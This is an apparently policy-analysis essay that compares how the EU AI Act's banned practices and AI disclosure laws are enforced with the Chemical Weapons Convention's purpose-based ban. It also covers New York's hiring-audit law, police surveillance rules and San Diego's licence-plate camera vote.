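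Part of the evidence came from a public consultation in the summer of 2025, which drew 547 responses. Among the organisations that replied, companies sent the most responses (150), followed by associations (93) and civil society groups (56). Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans, and most did not ask to remove any existing one. This is the best available sign of industry's attitude to the older bans, but it is weak because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question about the list of bans as satisfied with it, and didn't publish separate figures for companies.

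The Commission also looked at 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Nearly half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those, roughly 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or seemed serious enough to test against it. Sexual deepfakes stood out as the clear gap. The database draws mainly on news reports from around the world, so it is a poor guide to how common any practice is in Europe, and it will tend to miss harms that victims don't know about, such as having their emotions secretly scored.

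Some respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. But those rules weren't in force yet, so nobody could have collected such evidence. By this reasoning, a practice can stay off the list of banned practices for years because the milder rules meant to cover it keep getting postponed.

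The review doesn't seem to have produced the nudification ban either. National governments told the Commission in May 2025 that they saw no need to change the list of prohibitions. By April 2026, a month before the review came out, Parliament and the Council were both proposing the addition in a bill meant mainly to simplify the Act. Changing Article 5 takes new legislation, whereas the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list itself, within set areas, so the bans are the slowest part of the Act to update. Politicians still added the ban once they were alarmed enough, and Parliament approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc.

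### Enforcement so far

For most of the time since February 2025, the first eight bans have had little enforcement. When the European Commission published its review in May 2026, the enforcement rules would not apply for more than two months, and countries were still designating the authorities responsible. The Commission expected to learn more once the prohibitions had applied for at least a year, though they had already applied for longer than that. When it announced the start of the ninth ban in December, it cited the maximum fines but mentioned no case in which anyone had paid a fine.

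Hungary tested the ban on live facial recognition soon after it took effect. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The Act's exception for suspects couldn't have justified live recognition, because it covers only serious crimes and attending a banned march was a minor offence. Whether Article 5 applied therefore depended on whether the police identified marchers in real time or photographed them and searched for the faces later, which the article does not prohibit.

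A huge crowd marched at Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police later said they would not take action against participants. The size of the crowd probably influenced that decision more than the AI Act did, since no regulator could yet fine anyone for breaking Article 5. The episode is still a warning about how Article 5 is worded. A government had openly announced that it would use facial recognition against peaceful demonstrators, which is close to the worst case that supporters of the ban had in mind, yet whether the plan was legal under Article 5 depended on how long the police waited before running the search.

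The Commission acted faster on the ninth ban, which covers nudification apps. On the day the ban took effect, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how they kept these apps from spreading through their services, and whether they had properly assessed the risk that their services fuel gender-based violence. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which already applied to those companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing images afterwards or being transparent about them was "not nearly enough", but the Commission's own first step was still to ask for information.

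A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the way enforcement is divided gives some cause for concern. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms, and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities handle most of the rest. AlgorithmWatch points out that most large general-purpose systems already have safeguards against this material, and Shultz and colleagues find that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore. National authorities will therefore have to handle most of the hardest cases, and some of these authorities were still being set up in the spring of 2026. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court,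 but a victim who wants to sue an anonymous website first has to find out who runs it.

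## How the chemical weapons ban deals with new agents and dual-use chemicals

The EU had to amend its AI Act to add nudification apps to the list of forbidden practices. The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly avoids this problem because its ban on chemical weapons also covers substances that aren't on its lists. Those lists mainly determine what governments must declare and which factories inspectors can visit.

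### Any poison meant as a weapon

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

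The treaty permits the use of chemicals for peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits their use for protection against chemical weapons (testing gas masks, for example), for military purposes that don't rely on their toxicity, and for law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

This wording covers agents that nobody has invented yet. If a chemist discovers a new poison tomorrow, any amount that a government makes to kill people is a chemical weapon, even if diplomats don't yet know the poison exists. A drug company can study the same substance as a possible medicine without breaking any rule.

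Article II makes it easier to deal with the usual difficulty of proving intent because it treats peaceful purposes as the exception, so a government caught with a large amount of poison has to explain it. Others can then check whether the types and quantities fit that explanation. A few grams of nerve agent are consistent with testing protective clothing, but a hundred tonnes stored beside empty shells are not. The treaty's definition of a production facility also considers purpose and quantity. It can include equipment for making an unlisted chemical with weapons potential if the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of that chemical a year.

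Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose when the amount is tiny, since a research laboratory and an assassin might hold the same few milligrams. The evidence then has to come from what happened. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in prison in February 2024. In *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), published on the Swedish government's website, the five governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from him. They pointed out that the toxin doesn't occur naturally in Russia, and that Russia, which was holding Navalny, had the means, motive and opportunity to poison him.

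Epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's lists. Russia denied the accusation, and its representative at the OPCW argued that the toxin was outside the organisation's mandate, according to Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026). Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW laboratory, told Meduza that "any kind of toxic chemical" can fall under the treaty. The OPCW's director-general confirmed that epibatidine does, according to the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026).

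Russia would probably have won its argument under a list-based ban. It lost, but has faced few consequences so far. Britain was still demanding answers to formal questions in March 2026, and Blum expected only "diplomatic ping-pong".

### Lists that decide who has to report

The treaty's disclosure rules use three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals with mainly military uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. Schedule 3 chemicals have the widest industrial use.

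The rules for Schedule 1 come close to a ban on the substances themselves. *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a part of the treaty's Verification Annex reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits each member state to one tonne of these chemicals in total, held only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The rules are looser for some scientific and medical work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it. A government must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but same-day notice is enough for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin.

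The annex sets quantities for dual-use chemicals per factory site. The figures below come from the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and the *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

| Chemical | Declare above, per year | Inspectors can visit above, per year | Minimum notice of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, specially marked | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours |
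| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B (precursors) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

Phosgene, for example, is on Schedule 3. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A factory that makes 20 tonnes a year has nothing to declare under that schedule. If it makes 100 tonnes, its government must report the site's name, owner and location, the purpose of the production, and a rough range for the amount (in this case, 30 to 200 tonnes). If it makes 5,000 tonnes, the OPCW may also pick the site at random for inspection. Inspectors then have up to 24 hours to check that the work matches the declaration and that the factory isn't making anything on Schedule 1.

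Whether the phosgene is legal depends on its intended use, not on any of these quantities. The treaty permits 100,000 tonnes for making plastics but bans an army from keeping even one kilogram for gassing soldiers.

Inspections are less frequent than the thresholds suggest. Under the Schedule 3 rules, a country's yearly inspections, including those of factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, can't exceed three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, so the average site would be inspected at most once every fifty years.

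The treaty sensibly covers factories that make unlisted chemicals. The UK government (2016) explains in its guidance to companies that these factories are relevant because their equipment is versatile, and NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, puts the inspection threshold for them at 200 tonnes. Inspectors can therefore still visit some factories whose chemicals are missing from the schedules. But when they take samples at Schedule 2 and 3 sites, the annex directs them to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, which would not include a new, unlisted agent.

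A chemical missing from the treaty's schedules is therefore monitored less closely, but a weapon made from it is still illegal. Members must also declare any such weapon they already have, because they must declare everything that meets Article II's definition of a chemical weapon.

### Novichok and the first change to the list

Novichok is the common name for a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The treaty's schedules didn't include them when it took effect in 1997, and members left the schedules unchanged for more than twenty years, despite published accusations that Soviet scientists had worked on such agents. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the eventual change to poisonings in England in 2018. On 4 March, somebody used one of these agents in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy,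 and his daughter. In June, the same chemical poisoned two more people nearby and killed one of them, Dawn Sturgess. She had handled a perfume bottle, and a British inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian agents had thrown it away.

Britain accused Russia of using a chemical weapon, or of losing control of one, without waiting for the treaty's list of chemicals to be amended. Russia called the accusation "unfounded". The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though its report did not use the word "Novichok".

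Until 2020, Novichok agents were missing from Schedule 1, so they were not subject to its one-tonne ceiling, yearly declarations or systematic inspections. Alastair Hay, a British toxicologist quoted by The Wire, said of the change that the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals". That is true of honest laboratories and companies, but a government hiding a weapons programme, as Britain alleged Russia had done since the 1970s, would have been very unlikely to declare the agents.

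Adding the agents took a lot of negotiation. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed two families of chemicals, and Russia proposed five. Both proposals covered the Salisbury chemical, according to CBW Events. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, adopted the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February, after delegations questioned whether its fifth family belonged on Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the January decision, and Burundi objected to the February one.

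The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position once the others accepted its alternative proposal. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), the full conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

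The new list soon proved incomplete. After Navalny was poisoned on 20 August 2020, laboratory tests found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list (OPCW, 2020). There's no evidence that the poisoners chose it because it was unlisted, and doing so would have given them no legal advantage. As the Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains, the general purpose criterion prohibits using any toxic agent as a chemical weapon.

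Kelle still saw the episode as a warning. A list can't fully express a general prohibition, and if governments focus only on the list, they may come to treat it as the whole prohibition. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

### The record

The treaty has done extremely well at eliminating the chemical weapons that governments declared. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside. By October 2020 members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, over 98% of what they had declared, with OPCW inspectors checking the work. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile on 7 July 2023, according to PolicyRisk's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2026).

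Routine industry inspections have taken place since the 1990s, but recently there have been fewer than some members want. Britain's March 2026 statement supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", presumably per year.

No state has ever used the treaty's strongest tool, the challenge inspection. Under Article IX, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. In 2018 Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. It didn't put formal questions to Russia, a milder procedure than a challenge inspection, even though Russia had invited it to. By 2026 Britain and its allies had gone slightly further and put formal questions to Russia about Navalny.

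Governments probably avoid requesting challenge inspections because finding nothing would seem to clear the accused country, which could also demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but after nearly thirty years without one, a government planning to cheat has good reason to discount it.

### Where it failed

Syria is the ban's worst failure. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW investigators attributed several of the attacks to his forces, and some of them involved chlorine, which waterworks use to purify drinking water. Chlorine is on none of the schedules,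 so those attacks counted as chemical weapons use only because of the general purpose criterion.

The disclosure rules did worse than the prohibition here, but they helped somewhat. From 2014 on, the OPCW refused to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, so other governments knew something was wrong. They suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in 2021, but inspectors didn't find the weapons until May 2026, about a year and a half after rebels overthrew Assad. By then, the new government had helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Russia's delegate to the UN Security Council objected that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame.

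By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Destroying the rest may be slow. France told the Council that the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, and Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

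Syria is the clearest example of how unreliable self-declaration is when the declaring party wants to deceive. Inspectors could establish that Syria's account was inconsistent, but Syria replaced it with a true one only after a change of government.

The treaty binds states, not private groups. In March 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Sarin is on Schedule 1, but a government can declare only the laboratories it knows about. The treaty requires its members to make the prohibitions part of their own criminal law, which leaves the police to catch such groups.

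Other disputes have been about the permitted purposes. Police may use riot-control agents such as tear gas, but Article I, in the Alva Myrdal Centre's copy, forbids them "as a method of warfare". OPCW teams visited Ukraine in September and October 2024 and again in February and March 2025, and found that riot-control agents had been used at the front. The OPCW's reports identified the chemicals but not the users. FDD (2025), an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Russia, presents the findings as confirmation of Russian use. In March 2026 Britain welcomed the OPCW's promise to provide expertise to help Ukraine identify those responsible.

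The treaty's exception for law enforcement has caused trouble because it does not specify which chemicals police may use. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a chemical that acts on the central nervous system into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Russia could argue that the operation was legal under the exception.

After years of argument about such chemicals, members voted 85 to 10 in December 2021, with Russia opposed, for an understanding that using them as aerosols is not consistent with law enforcement. The understanding interprets the convention but does not amend it. A purpose-based ban is hard to evade by changing the substance, but governments can still try to stretch a permitted purpose, and it took nineteen years to narrow the one for law enforcement.

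### Why the ban has held, and how far AI is similar

Whether the chemical weapons ban is a good precedent for AI depends on why governments have mostly obeyed it, and some of those reasons apply to AI better than others.

A common explanation is that armies gave up little by accepting the ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* refers to a "general view that such weapons have little military utility", but notes that they have killed thousands of people since 1993. The exceptions fit the explanation fairly well, since Assad found chemical weapons useful for terrorising towns he couldn't retake and poisoners use them to kill individuals.

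The main reason for rejecting the analogy is that armies and companies expect a great deal from AI. Countries could not have banned the combustion engine just because tanks used it, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is less like a weapon than like the combustion engine or electricity, a general-purpose technology with many applications.

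Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth defend a limited version of the analogy in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They compare past attempts to restrict weapons and conclude that success depends on a weapon's military value, how horrible people think it is, and how politically feasible the restriction is. They therefore think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but bans on specific military applications may be possible.

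These positions are closer than they look, because the chemical treaty doesn't ban chemistry. The comparison with electricity is therefore a strong objection to banning AI but a much weaker one to banning a particular use of it. Whether a ban on a use holds depends on how valuable that use is. An employer can stop scoring its staff's emotions without losing much, so that ban may well hold for the same reason the chemical one has. Police value facial recognition highly, and Virginia and New Orleans both loosened their bans on it.

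The norm against chemical weapons is also unusually strong. Governments accused of using them deny it, and hardly any defend their use. Even in 2019, with Russia accused of the Salisbury attack, every member including Russia agreed to list the Novichok agents. Forbidden uses of AI mostly lack this stigma. Hungary, for example, openly planned to use facial recognition to identify Pride marchers. Sexual images of children are the exception, but people condemned those long before AI could make them.

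Physical evidence may be the largest difference between banning chemical weapons and banning uses of AI. Chemicals are made in tonnes, in factories whose pipes and waste tanks inspectors can sample, and they leave traces in victims. European laboratories identified the poison in Navalny's case although Russia had controlled the body and at first refused to give it to his family. When a police officer asks a friend to run a face search, the only trace may be a log entry that the friend's department controls. A job applicant rejected by software because of her accent has no physical evidence for a laboratory to test.

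The closest AI equivalent to a chemical precursor is the specialised computing hardware that developers need to train the most capable models. This hardware is bulky, expensive and fairly easy to count, so inspecting large training projects is more plausible than inspecting uses. But once a model exists, people can copy it and run it with far less equipment. Enforcing a ban on a particular use would then mean watching many more potential violators than the OPCW ever has.

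Industry also had reasons to cooperate. Weapons were a tiny part of the chemical business, so companies gave up few sales. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Chemical companies in those countries lost customers and suppliers, which gave them a reason to lobby their governments to join.

Part of this could transfer to AI. The EU already makes access to its market conditional on obeying the AI Act, and a group of countries could do the same with advanced chips or cloud computing. The companies' incentives are less promising, because a developer's most dangerous model is often also its best product, and an inspector who examined it closely might learn secrets worth billions. Chemical companies also worry about inspectors seeing their trade secrets, but they don't usually sell what the inspectors are looking for.

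The chemical treaty's drafting may transfer to AI better than its inspections. A general purpose criterion for AI would forbid any system intended for a stated harm, whatever technique it used, and could have covered nudification apps before legislators knew about them. Its weakness would be its reliance on intent. The EU's 2026 amendment partly addresses this by judging a provider on foreseeable results and safeguards, and the treaty's test of types and quantities suggests another approach. A company that says it uses face recognition to open the office door needs only the faces of its forty employees. A database of four million faces would be far too large for that purpose, just as a hundred tonnes of nerve agent would be far too much for any purpose the treaty permits.

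That test works for systems whose scale reveals their purpose, such as face databases and surveillance cameras, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, because one person can use the model to write letters while another uses an identical copy to write threats.

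## Whether disclosure duties are obeyed and change conduct

Syria filed a false declaration under the chemical weapons treaty, and inspectors spent more than ten years asking questions without getting a true one. Disclosure laws for AI also rely mostly on self-declaration, usually with fewer inspectors. These laws can fail in two separate ways. The people they cover may not disclose, or they may disclose and carry on as before.

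### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion software since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives ratios comparing how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. A ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign in American discrimination cases.

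Employers must also tell candidates in the city about the tool and explain how to ask for another selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to opt out. The right is weak because the city's rules don't require employers to offer an alternative.

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules define that standard narrowly. According to DLA Piper, a tool counts only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. For example, the law applies if a company gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and work experience 30% each. Nobody outside the company sees these weights. If the company cuts the score to 30% and raises the other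 two to 35%, the law no longer applies, although the software may still screen out most of the same applicants.

The rules are also loose about what an audit must cover. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone would miss bias if the tool gives men and women similar scores but recruiters ignore the women's. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so an employer with a bad result has a good reason not to publish it.

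In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, much as a job seeker would. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, under 5% in both cases. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

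The study doesn't show how many of the 373 employers without an audit, about 95% of those studied, broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their software fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

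Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. New York's hiring software may be mostly fair, or employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law didn't cover them. The published audits would look the same either way. They are also poor evidence on whether the law made hiring fairer, because the public wouldn't see whether an employer had fixed a biased tool before its audit, or had given the tool slightly less weight and skipped the audit.

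### Checking the employers who had already come forward

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints, and complaints had trouble arriving. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that somebody told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. (Their firm sells audits of AI hiring tools, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.)

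DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. One company may account for several of these. All 32 companies were chosen because they had published an audit, so they were probably among the most diligent employers in the city. The review did not look for employers without a published audit.

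DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. This undermines its point about the lack of evidence, because a department that doesn't look for employers that fail to disclose will not find much evidence against them.

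Employers may now face a greater risk of being fined. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells businesses to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from DCWP, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. If DCWP imposed the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a single unaudited tool could cost an employer more than half a million dollars in a year.

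But the narrow definition looks likely to stay for now. DCWP could change it, since it is in the department's own rules, but DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes up to June 2027 and includes nothing on hiring software. Better enforcement of the present rules would catch employers who plainly rely on a tool and publish nothing, but would do little about those who give the tool 30% of the weight.

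### Surveillance policies without a vote

Laws on police surveillance allow a fairer comparison with city bans on facial recognition, because they cover the same departments and often the same tools. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 relies almost entirely on disclosure and does not let the City Council reject a technology. The New York Police Department (NYPD) must publish a policy for each surveillance technology 90 days before using it and accept public comments. The department's inspector general checks compliance.

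In January 2021 the New York police published 36 draft policies, officially disclosing tools that many New Yorkers had known about only from lawsuits and news reports. The inspector general reviewed the policies in 2022 and found that the department had mostly followed the letter of the law, but many policies covered a whole group of tools in general language and did not name the agencies that received the data. If a department can define "a technology" broadly enough, it rarely has to announce a new one. In 2023, for example, the police introduced a robot dog and other new devices by adding them to policies they had already published.

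The Council amended the Act in 2025 to require a separate policy for each technology and the names of outside agencies that receive data. Disclosure helped bring about this change, but it took more than four years. Because the policies were published, the inspector general and campaigners could show how vague they were, and the Council then required better policies and more disclosure.

There is little sign that the Act reduced surveillance. The NYPD's face recognition unit received 9,850 search requests in 2019, the year before the Act, and nothing in the Act would have lowered that number. In San Francisco, which has about a tenth of New York's population, reporters found roughly one request a year under the ban. The comparison is crude, since the San Francisco figure is a minimum and the New York figure predates the Act, but those problems don't explain so large a gap.

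Publishing a policy also didn't stop officers from bypassing it. NYPD policy generally limits face searches to arrest photographs. In 2025, defence lawyers in a criminal case against a student protester discovered that a city fire marshal had run the student's picture through Clearview AI and passed the results to the police. The published policies contained no sign of the search. Austin's officers similarly got face search results from a suburb while a ban was in force.

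### San Diego turns off its cameras

San Diego's surveillance rule, the Trust Ordinance, is stronger than New York's because the city council reviews a report on surveillance tools each year and can then change or withdraw its approval. In November 2026 the council used that power to end the city's use of licence-plate readers supplied by Flock Safety.

The vote formally came out of the review. PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, campaigned against the cameras and reposted a report by the local broadcaster KPBS as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). According to that report, the council was due to hear the annual report in December, but the council president moved it up to 16 November after news broke that the police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. The council voted 7 to 0, with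 two members absent.

It is more doubtful that the filed report changed anyone's mind. Council majorities had approved the cameras in 2023 and several times afterwards, most recently about five months before the vote. In October, Councilman Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support, saying families feared the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Later that month, a council committee voted to end the contract, though the full council still had to approve the decision and the mayor could veto it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Councilman Raul Campillo, until then a supporter, changed sides when he learned of the alleged misuse. The mayor then promised not to use his veto, although a month earlier he had said limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals".

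The ordinance gave the council the occasion and the legal power to act, but fear of deportations and a news story seem to account for most of the votes. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) also links the decision to members' changes of position and growing concern about police abuse.

An earlier episode in the same city gives a rough idea of what the ordinance added. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which reposts a San Diego Union-Tribune article, recounts that about a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras to monitor traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 streetlights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, residents objected, and the whole system was switched off in 2020, before the Trust Ordinance existed. So public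 anger could end a camera programme without the ordinance. But with a review already scheduled, the second programme ended four days after the scandal broke, and the council had to take a public vote.

By noon the next day, every officer had lost access to the system except two administrators who were shutting it down, and the city arranged for Flock to delete whatever the police hadn't already saved as evidence. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off such a network.

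The review allowed about three years of use that a ban would have prevented and that many residents now regard as a mistake. It also let the council keep the cameras for as long as it believed in them, which supporters would count as an advantage. A later council could still approve new ones, and the city had already brought back streetlight cameras three years after turning off the first set. A ban would have had to be repealed first, though legislators in New Orleans and Virginia have loosened bans.

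### The EU register and its missing reasons

The EU's high-risk database partly addresses the problem that defeated Local Law 144. The AI Act exempts some systems in high-risk categories, such as hiring or credit, because they do so little. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It might decide, for example, that software that only sorts job applications by language performs a "narrow procedural task". A system that profiles people can't be exempted. Under Article 49(2), a provider that exempts its own system must still enter it in the public database, so there is a record of the decision.

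In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing that duty as part of a package meant to cut paperwork. This was reasonable from a provider's point of view, since a company that had concluded its product was not high-risk would no longer have to register it. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that dropping registration would undermine accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption too freely. Without registration, outsiders could not distinguish a wrongly exempted system from one that was never close to the high-risk list. New York has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot tell what a missing audit means.

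The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty in July 2026, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removed two of the required items. Providers will no longer have to enter a short summary of why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or list the countries where it is available. They will still have to give their name, the system's purpose and the exemption they rely on.

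The first deletion matters more. A reader will see that a company claims its hiring tool does a narrow procedural task, but not why it thinks so. The company must still write down its assessment before selling the product, and national authorities can demand to see it. The public version is therefore now a list of products that regulators might investigate, which is useful if they do investigate but much less useful to a reporter or a rejected applicant.

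The database offers no evidence on compliance yet, because the rules that define these high-risk categories apply only from December 2027. It will have gaps even then, since a high-risk system already on the market by that date is generally exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A company could keep selling an old hiring tool for years without registering it, as long as it did not change the design significantly.

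### How much registers leave out

Governments that already run registers have found them hard to fill. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the national algorithm register, which anyone can search. Few of the missing entries were violations, because some of the systems were still experiments and the law did not yet require registration.

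The Court could calculate that figure only because it made its own inventory. Most registers have no such check. City & State (2026) reports that New York City still relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out advice from a 2023 state audit. A city spokesman pointed out that the latest annual report, published in March, listed a record number of tools. The list alone doesn't show whether agencies are reporting more honestly or buying more AI.

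The cheapest improvement would be to compare a register with records that agencies keep for other reasons, especially invoices. An agency that pays a software company every month would have trouble claiming that it forgot to list the system, but the check would miss free tools and tools built in-house.

### Labels on synthetic content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure to people who interact with an AI system or see its output. Since August 2026, chatbot makers have had to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Makers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output so that other software can detect it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must generally say so. The European Parliament and Council gave makers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

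It is too early to know how many companies comply, but a study from before the duty began provides a baseline. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 18%. Repeating the study now would give one of the cleaner measurements of an AI disclosure law, because a researcher can generate an image and look for the mark. Outsiders cannot check compliance with Local Law 144 this way because they cannot see how an employer uses its software.

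Visible labels may backfire if only some companies comply. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false news headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Labels on AI images might similarly lead viewers to take an unlabelled fake for a photograph. If so, labelling half of all fakes could bring much less than half the benefit of labelling them all, and the people most intent on deceiving will be the last to comply.

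### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

The standard evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from two older American laws. Researchers have had decades to test their effects, and the evidence for both has weakened under scrutiny, much more for one than for the other.

Compliance is the strong point of restaurant hygiene grades. An inspector scores the restaurant and issues the card, so the restaurant supplies none of the information, and customers can see whether the card is in the window. In an early study, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles County with the rest of California and estimated a fall of about 20% in the county's hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Advocates of disclosure have cited that estimate ever since.

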